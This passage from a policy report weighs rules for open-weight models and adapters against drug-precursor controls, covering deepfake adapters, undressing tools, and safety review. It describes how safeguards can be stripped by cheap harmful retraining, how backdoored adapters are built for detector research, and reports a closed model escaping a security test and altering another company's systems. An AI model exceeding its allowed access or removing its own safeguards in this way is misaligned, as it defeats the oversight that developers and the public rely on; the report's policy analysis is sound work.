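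Civitai lost its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer buy the site's currency by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, however innocent. It said it had to do this to continue its talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

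The ban removed at least 50,000 models. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth, on Hugging Face. The true share was probably higher, because the reporter could find only copies listed on one archive site and volunteers were still uploading more. Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent, but it had no explicit rule against models of real people.

The copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. Users had to know about the archive site and look the model up there, so a casual visitor was much less likely to come across the files.

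*Monet* found a sudden jump in listings on the archive site CivArchive. Of the harmful models in its sample that appeared in April 2025, 62% were on CivArchive, and 79% of those dated from 24 April, the day after Civitai's first rule change. The study calls this a migration, but CivArchive takes all its listings from other sites, so a single bulk import could have produced the same jump. The number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, though the May figure is too early to show the effect of a ban announced on 22 May.

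By the end of May 2026, CivArchive listed 8,318 models that *Monet* classed as harmful because they were made for a purpose that at least one of seven hubs restricts. Their original hubs had banned 997 of them, about 12%, but users could still get them through the archive. Most of the others were still available on their original hubs, and some of them may break only another hub's rules.

Much of this archive depends on a small number of people, since 424 accounts held all the backup files that *Monet* traced on Hugging Face. Closing those accounts would be the step most like shutting down a rogue chemical company, but it would also remove many other files. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, of which *Monet* had identified 365 as harmful. Deleting one repository would remove about 26 other files for every known harmful one, and would achieve little unless the other was deleted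 too. Volunteers also have software that uploads files in batches, so they could probably rebuild the archive faster than drug makers recovered from the 1995 closure.

Payment companies had more influence over Civitai because a commercial hub needs to accept card payments and has few processors to choose from. Payment companies can also affect several hubs at once. Some makers moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which soon tightened its own rules under similar pressure. 404 Media reported that makers were running out of easy places to host their models. Payment companies could also act against people who sell harmful models, such as the operators of a network of 668 models that *Monet* linked to 914 completed commissions.

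Payment companies have little power over volunteers who share files for free. They are also a poor substitute for a regulator, because they do not have to publish evidence or consider lawful uses before they make a demand. Civitai's ban, for example, removed models of Vladimir Putin that people might have used for satire.

### Private sharing and hosts abroad

From June to November 2025, beginning less than three weeks after Civitai's ban, *It Takes a Forum* followed a 4chan community that makes fake intimate images. Members shared adapters through file-sharing services and private chat groups. Some said they used private groups because they believed American law did not reach them there.

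The community's guides linked to 156 adapters depicting 141 famous women. That is about 0.3% of the 50,000 that Civitai had deleted, although private collections may be much larger than what researchers can count. One user wrote that people had been forced to make new adapters privately since the ban, and that adapters for two celebrities could not be found. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the study came out.

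A government cannot easily order a host in another country to remove anything. Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem with foreign suppliers. The Czech Republic tightened its methamphetamine precursor rules in 2009, but arrests and poisonings did not fall. Researchers who studied the change suggested that organised groups had started buying supplies in neighbouring countries with looser rules. Those groups still had to carry the supplies across a border, whereas someone who downloads an adapter from abroad has no physical goods for customs to check.

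Stricter rules in one country can move hosting elsewhere without reducing the supply. A government could order internet providers to block a foreign hub, but the same file might be on a domestic hub under a bland name. Sharing file hashes would help hubs find such copies, even without a treaty.

### The case for friction

Removal could still reduce misuse. Many people who would misuse a one-click tool will not search an archive, learn to train an adapter or buy a better graphics card. A ban could deter them even if determined users got around it.

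*It Takes a Forum*, the 4chan study, found that users who could not make fake images themselves posted 17,702 requests for others to make them, and only 62 (0.4%) received a response. The true figure is probably higher, because the software that labelled the posts missed some replies and some people may have received images privately. Even so, people who wanted an image clearly could not count on getting one. Frustration may also have led some of them to learn to make images themselves. Of 71 named users who began making images after taking part in the community in some other way, 40 had previously dealt with members who taught the techniques.

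Evidence from another 4chan board looks less encouraging. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) counted 24,105 fake sexual images and videos of real people over 41 days in early 2026. A small group of producers kept the board active, and the most prolific made 780 items. About a third of the items were videos, although running a popular open video model at home takes about three times as much graphics memory as running a common image model.

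When a few people produce most of the material, friction reduces the number of users more than the amount of harm. Suppose 90 casual users make one image each and 10 determined users make 20 each. If a ban deters 60 of the casual users and none of the determined ones, the number of users falls by 60%, but the number of images falls by only 21%, from 290 to 230. The ban still protects the people those 60 users would have targeted. Friction is much less reassuring for a danger such as a biological weapon, where one determined user could be enough.

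Making adapters harder to access also achieves little if an easier tool is available on the same site. Hugging Face hosts small web applications, called Spaces, that let visitors run a model in their browser without downloading anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report from AI Forensics, describes how researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but never produced a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded photograph.

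That comes to roughly 650 attempts in a week on Spaces that did not advertise sexual content. Some of the people in the photographs may have been AI-generated, and visitors to these Spaces may not be typical of Hugging Face's users. But demand is plainly large among people who want a result without any technical work. The researchers also reviewed the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the model's output, and none checked the user's request.

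Spaces run on the hub's own servers, so the hub can block a request or switch off a tool. If the aim is to deter casual users, hosted tools are a better place to start than adapters.

They may also be more relevant to most victims. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the material on the 4chan board depicted non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The real shift may be smaller, because some earlier work examined a site that allowed only celebrity targets, and the classifier used to separate the two groups was 88% accurate in a small test. In the AI Forensics experiment, recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests. Removing every celebrity adapter would not protect a student whose classmate uploads their photograph to an undressing tool.

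### Controls inside the base model

Before release, developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data or make safeguards harder to remove. Filtering the data comes closest to removing something users cannot easily replace, because few people could train another large base model on the missing material.

Results so far are mixed, as the tests on biological risks described earlier showed. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% as much computing as training the model but discarded many harmless documents. A model trained on filtered data may still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answer.

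Safeguards that resist removal after training have proved harder to build. When outside researchers test these defences, even the best last only several hundred rounds of harmful retraining, though developers often report thousands. The stronger defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some filtered models have withstood thousands of rounds, but an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

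These defences are therefore another kind of friction. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that retraining burdensome enough. Having to spend tens of dollars would deter some casual users but not an organised group. Filtering an entire scientific field out of the training data looks more promising, particularly if the missing data is hard to collect.

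Before regulators could rely on a model's resistance to retraining, they would need to know how strong it is. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before release.

Earlier controls also do nothing about models people have already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose deciding how openly to release each new model according to its risks and the evidence that its safeguards work. They argue that licence terms are a weak alternative, citing reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Their proposal depends on developers acting together, because one company can publish the kind of model another has judged too dangerous to release. Users can then switch suppliers, much as American methamphetamine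 users did.

### The dispute over the US safety review

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models. Few details are public, but the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) partly attributes this exclusion to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. They were responding to officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models.

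MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a mistake, since they promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to their needs. But he argues that publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to scrutinize that version less because of it.

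Reviewers could test an open model with its safeguards already removed. The test would show what the model can do after someone has modified it, so the review would still be useful if users later stripped out the safeguards. This is a better answer to the usual objection, that such tampering makes reviewing open models pointless, than MacCarthy's reply that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. That reply is weak because the company running a closed model can still repair or withdraw it.

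Critics also say the government could not enforce a ban on a model that failed, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy responds that users would still need a hub to download it from or a cloud company to run it, and that American law can reach many of those businesses. Driving the model underground would make it less attractive to ordinary users, even if some people still obtained it. He accepts that foreign hosts would remain a problem and calls for cooperation with other countries, especially China.

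His argument about cloud companies is strongest for the largest open models, which need far more hardware than most people own. It is much weaker for the models with 7 or 8 billion weights that people commonly modify at home. A review could keep a dangerous model of that size out of circulation only by stopping its release before anyone downloads it.

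## Effects on open research and small developers

A review that blocks a dangerous release also keeps the model from everyone who had a lawful use for it. Chemical regulators have faced this problem for decades. Before proposing to reform its chemical rules, the European Commission asked companies how the rules and the illicit trade affected their research.

### What precursor rules cost laboratories

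Of 36 surveyed companies that handle Category 1 chemicals, 10 do research. Fifteen companies reported side effects from the growing illicit trade in designer precursors, and 6 of them said research on new chemicals had become harder and more expensive because they had less access to certain substances. The samples are small, and the figures do not show how many projects companies delayed or dropped.

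One distributor supplies pharmaceutical laboratories with compounds to screen as possible drugs, rarely selling more than 5 to 10 milligrams at a time, less than half the weight of a grain of rice. Under the present rules, a laboratory that wants this much of a Category 1 chemical needs a licence, just as a factory buying tonnes does. The European Commission estimates that obtaining a licence costs €165 to €300, which most companies can afford. The wait is a bigger problem for a laboratory that only wants to find out whether a compound is worth studying.

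The pending EU regulation would ease this. The Commission could set amounts below which ordinary Category 1 chemicals need no licence. The regulation would generally ban designer precursors, but a researcher who needed a small quantity would only have to notify the authority beforehand, and larger quantities would require a licence. According to an EU notice to trading partners, republished by the Bangladesh Trade Portal, the purpose of the work may also determine which procedure applies. Notification still lets officials investigate, but the researcher does not have to wait for a licence.

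Officials fear that exempting small amounts would encourage illicit buyers to order many small parcels online, where authorities find trade harder to monitor. The European Commission considers the risk limited because, for example, a single gram of pseudoephedrine would cost more to ship than to buy. But it also notes that pseudoephedrine is typically used in small kitchen laboratories, whose owners may be willing to pay for shipping.

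Broad listings can also discourage research that the law allows. One respondent told the Commission that if officials automatically treated certain transactions as suspicious, suppliers might stop selling even unlisted chemicals. In *New rules on drug precursors*, the EU's Economic and Social Committee calls for regulators to publish complete lists of exemptions and to answer quickly when a laboratory asks whether a substance is covered. It also wants inspectors to keep research plans confidential. The Brussels Times reported that the parliamentary committees that backed the draft added lower licence fees for small businesses and possible waivers for public-interest research bodies.

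### Why a near-ban is cheap for designer precursors

Lawful use of designer precursors in the EU averaged about 70 kilograms a year between 2018 and 2022, or 0.002% of lawful use of all Category 1 chemicals. Over the same years, authorities seized about 40 tonnes of them a year on average, nearly 600 times as much. For precursors as a whole, however, lawful use far exceeds the amount involved in incidents.

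The lawful users are also easy to find because only 105 companies and institutions hold licences for designer precursors. The European Commission says all of them are also licensed for the related traditional precursor. The chemical industry would like the ban to exempt anyone who already has a precursor licence, according to Cefic's *View paper on the revision of the EU drug precursor regulations*. This exemption would cover all 105 without further paperwork, but it would not help a university laboratory that had never held a licence.

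Notification will not suit everyone either, because some of the 105 licence holders must use far more than a screening laboratory does and would probably still need a licence. Shared equally among them, 70 kilograms a year comes to about 670 grams each, enough for more than 60,000 orders of 10 milligrams.

Adapters specialised in child sexual abuse images come closest to having no lawful use, since almost the only people with a lawful reason to handle them are investigators and people who build detectors. Adapters made to put a named person into sexual images without consent are similar, but very few other kinds are. A near-ban on these two kinds, with an exception for vetted researchers, would hinder open research very little.

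Adapters that remove refusals do not belong in this group, since many of their users may have lawful purposes.

The adapters with hidden backdoors described earlier came from researchers who made them to test detectors. For now, a ban on possessing such files would probably mainly affect people trying to learn how to detect them.

### Who depends on adapters

The surveys described earlier mostly counted harmful files, so there is much less data on useful ones. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, acknowledge that few studies have measured the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models. They rely partly on indirect evidence, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year before. GitHub also recorded a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it attributed partly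 to open AI tools.

A small firm can keep one base model and load a different adapter for each customer or task. Groups working in less common languages can train an adapter on their own texts and combine it with someone else's adapter for a particular task, much as in the research on combined models that Chan and colleagues cited. A rule that required approval for every new combination would burden such users most, because combining files is the main attraction for them.

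If a hub judged adapters only by their effect, it could treat an adapter from a hospital or scientific group that accidentally weakened a model's refusals the same as one designed to remove them.

Even a deliberately "uncensored" model can benefit the public. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese language model whose developer had trained it to follow the government's political line. Asked about detention camps in Xinjiang, Qwen 2 called them a complete lie. A public fine-tune called Dolphin, which took about 0.03% as long to train as Qwen 2 itself, described the detention of an estimated one million or more people. Dolphin was not always accurate, and named the wrong governing party in Taiwan. But a hub that removed every model with fewer refusals than its parent would have removed Dolphin and kept the model that denied the camps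 existed.

Safety researchers need misbehaving models too. To train and test one backdoor detector, researchers made hundreds of adapters, many of them with backdoors. If researchers publish backdoored adapters so that others can repeat the work, a hub's scanner should flag every one. The flags would be correct, since the backdoors are real, but the hub would need a way to record that the maker had disclosed the backdoor and had a reason for including it.

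### Where rules have already got in the way

Few cases of hub rules blocking research are documented, partly because people who are refused access have little reason to announce it. In one case, a robotics researcher publicly asked Meta to reconsider a refusal, but nobody outside Meta knows why the company refused. Meta's review can also delay access for a few days, which is a minor nuisance for a long project but an obstacle for a student with a deadline or a team comparing 20 gated models.

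Research on detecting child sexual abuse material offers clearer evidence. Because generating such images can be a crime even for testers, Suriyakumar and colleagues had to design a test that produced no images, and Africa and colleagues trained their detector on lawful adapters. There are good reasons to keep the prohibition, and it did not stop either project, but it affected what the researchers could build and how directly they could test their work.

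Delay may hurt small developers more than fees. Howard says that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can completely change a model's behaviour. If approval took three months, as it can for a chemical licence, the wait would be hundreds of times longer than the training. A company could plan around that, but many hobbyists would give up or publish somewhere else.

### What could replace a small amount

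Since one copy of an adapter allows unlimited use, regulators would need another way to let researchers do limited work without a full licence.

| Substitute | What the researcher gets | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from a model that the hub runs | The ability to inspect or change the weights |
| Institutional account | The files, for an approved team | Access for people without an institution |
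| Delayed release | The files, after a period of testing | Time |
| Method without weights | Instructions and measurements | The ability to check the original files |

Hosted access comes closest to restoring a quantity limit. The hub keeps the adapter on its own servers, loads it with a base model and lets the researcher send requests. It can then count the requests, allow perhaps the first thousand after a simple notification, and require a licence for more. A US government report from 2024 discusses a broader version called structured access. Under NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of that report, the rules could set out separately who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into a product. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration.)

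Researchers can measure how often a model refuses by counting requests, but studying why it refuses usually requires examining its weights or internal activity. Most of the backdoor detectors described earlier could not have been developed with hosted access alone.

Researchers who need the files could use an institutional account. The institution would vouch for its staff, so the hub would not have to investigate each person. This would exclude independent researchers, who do a good deal of work on open models. As a partial remedy, a hub could accept a sponsor, such as a university or a non-profit group, for someone who works alone. In its advice on chemicals, the European Economic and Social Committee similarly wants small civil organisations to be able to appoint an existing member of staff as their responsible officer.

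Delayed release gives testers time to find problems before a file becomes impossible to recall. One expert told NTIA that developers should first offer a model through controlled access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period. For a major base model, that period could last months. The hub could scan an ordinary adapter automatically in minutes and publish it the same day. Only adapters of a listed type would wait longer.

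Publishing a method without the weights does the least to prevent misuse when a component is cheap to remake, because the instructions may be nearly as useful to a misuser as the file. Withholding the weights also makes results harder to check. But some research can be shared in a safer form. The backdoor detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs only 20 numbers from each adapter, so the team could share those numbers instead of the adapters. Other researchers could use them to test a new way of classifying adapters, and nobody could load them into a model. Researchers who wanted to try a different statistic would still need the original files.

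Notification would be a sensible starting point for most legitimate research on listed adapters. A researcher would tell the hub which file they needed and why, receive it at once, and accept that the hub might ask questions later. But if a file is so dangerous that one dishonest notification could lead to serious harm, the hub would have to check the request before releasing the file, because it could not get the file back.

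### NTIA and added risk

The US report recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It judged them by their marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing the weights adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. If a textbook gives the same dangerous answer as a model, publishing the model adds little risk.

This measure is useful, but it can mislead a hub that applies it to one file at a time. Suppose 100 people a year would commit fraud with the help of two similar uncensored models. If only one of the models were online, 95 of them would still do it, and with neither online, 20 would find another way. Each model adds only 5 cases while the other is available, so a hub that judged them separately would keep both, even though together they add 80. With thousands of uncensored models online, almost any single one will seem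 harmless by this measure, so the hub should estimate the harm with and without the whole class of files. But if other sites keep hosting those files, removing them from one hub achieves little, and the effect is closer to 5 cases than to 80.

NTIA expected restrictions to make advanced models harder to examine, slow work on safety and bias, and push investment and talent abroad. Much of its evidence came from written comments, often from organisations with an interest in openness. Stability AI, which makes open image models, argued that open models lower costs for small businesses. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, said that open weights let people outside the large companies study safety. Both claims are plausible, and the research described in earlier sections supports EleutherAI's, since much of it required downloadable weights. But neither claim establishes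 how much harm a narrow rule on a few types of adapter would do. NTIA accepted that targeted restrictions might do less damage than broad ones.

It also pointed out that people make sexual deepfakes and child abuse images with models far below the 10-billion-weight minimum in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A rule limited to large models would not have covered these smaller ones. Later counts of harmful image adapters support this point.

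Some commenters told NTIA that the US constitutional right to free speech protects the publication of model weights, as some courts have held for computer code, though others disagree. This right could limit government regulation, but a private hub could still set its own rules because the right restrains only the government.

The case for waiting has weakened since 2024. Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, found that open models were then 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. By mid-2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open model that came close to the leading models. An international scientific report from January 2025 also found broad agreement that future models would very probably give significant help to people with average expertise trying to create pathogens or carry out cyberattacks.

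Monitoring has not developed as the NTIA report advised. NTIA wanted the government to hire staff and learn to evaluate both open and closed models, but the voluntary US safety review of 2026 apparently leaves out open models. Monitoring also creates burdens, especially for small companies that would have to supply information, but model hubs already hold the files and could do much of the testing themselves.

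### Regulating uses instead of models

Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop an early method for fine-tuning language models, argues that the law should regulate the deployment of models, including deployment inside a company, but not their release. Release means giving someone the weights and code, while deployment means running them in a system that takes in requests and produces results. He says weights are only lists of numbers and can do no harm until someone deploys them.

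Howard's main target was SB 1047, the California bill. At the time, its sponsor proposed that the original developer would stop being liable for a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original computation. Dolphin's training took roughly one eight-hundredth of that, so Qwen's developer would have been liable for Dolphin, a model that contradicted its own. Howard thought no developer could accept that risk and still publish weights. He later learned that the drafters had meant the definition to cover only systems, and that it included models by mistake.

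His distinction works well for the image tools that Hugging Face runs on its own servers, because a rule on deployment would cover them without restricting anyone's research files.

Regulating deployment rather than components works badly against a person who makes deepfakes at home. That person is deploying a system, but nobody else can see it, and the model hub's last chance to intervene was when it supplied the adapter. The argument that weights are harmless by themselves would also rule out controls on chemical precursors. A drum of BMK, an amphetamine precursor, does nothing until someone uses it, and governments regulate it because they cannot watch every laboratory.

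Howard also says that released weights cannot technically be confined to a chosen group, since anyone can copy them. This is true of a popular base model, and it is a good reason not to rely on licences to control who uses one. The argument is less convincing for obscure adapters, some of which became harder to find after Civitai's ban. His case for leaving release unregulated is therefore strongest for base models, which have most of the lawful users, and weakest for adapters made for a single abusive purpose.

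### Releasing in stages according to evidence

Özcan and colleagues want developers of advanced models to show that the risks are under control before they may publish weights. They suggest building on the safety cases that the UK's AI Security Institute has developed. A safety case makes precise claims about a model, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is enough. Government institutes would set the tests and the risk thresholds, and an international standard might eventually replace them.

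This addresses a weakness in the current system, where each company sets its own safety standard. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. That July, DeepSeek's open R1 model, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, as Özcan and colleagues note, so R1 was not necessarily the more dangerous model, but nobody outside the companies could tell without a shared test.

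A safety case for an open-weight model would be harder to write than one for a closed model because it would have to cover what other people might do to the model after its release, including removing its safeguards. A developer could make a more credible case by showing that the model lacked dangerous knowledge than by showing that it refused dangerous requests.

The proposal applies to advanced models, so it spares most small developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded open language models are about 400 times larger than others, and do not want one rule for all of them. The drawback, which NTIA identified, is that a rule for large models leaves out the small ones people use to make deepfakes.

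Requiring a safety case for every adapter would not solve this. If a hub received 100,000 new adapters a month and spent one hour reviewing the evidence for each, it would need more than 600 full-time reviewers. Adapter makers would also have to produce that evidence, and few hobbyists could do so for even one base model, let alone every combination users might try. A hub could instead publish adapters by default and ask for evidence only when an adapter belonged to a listed type or failed a test.
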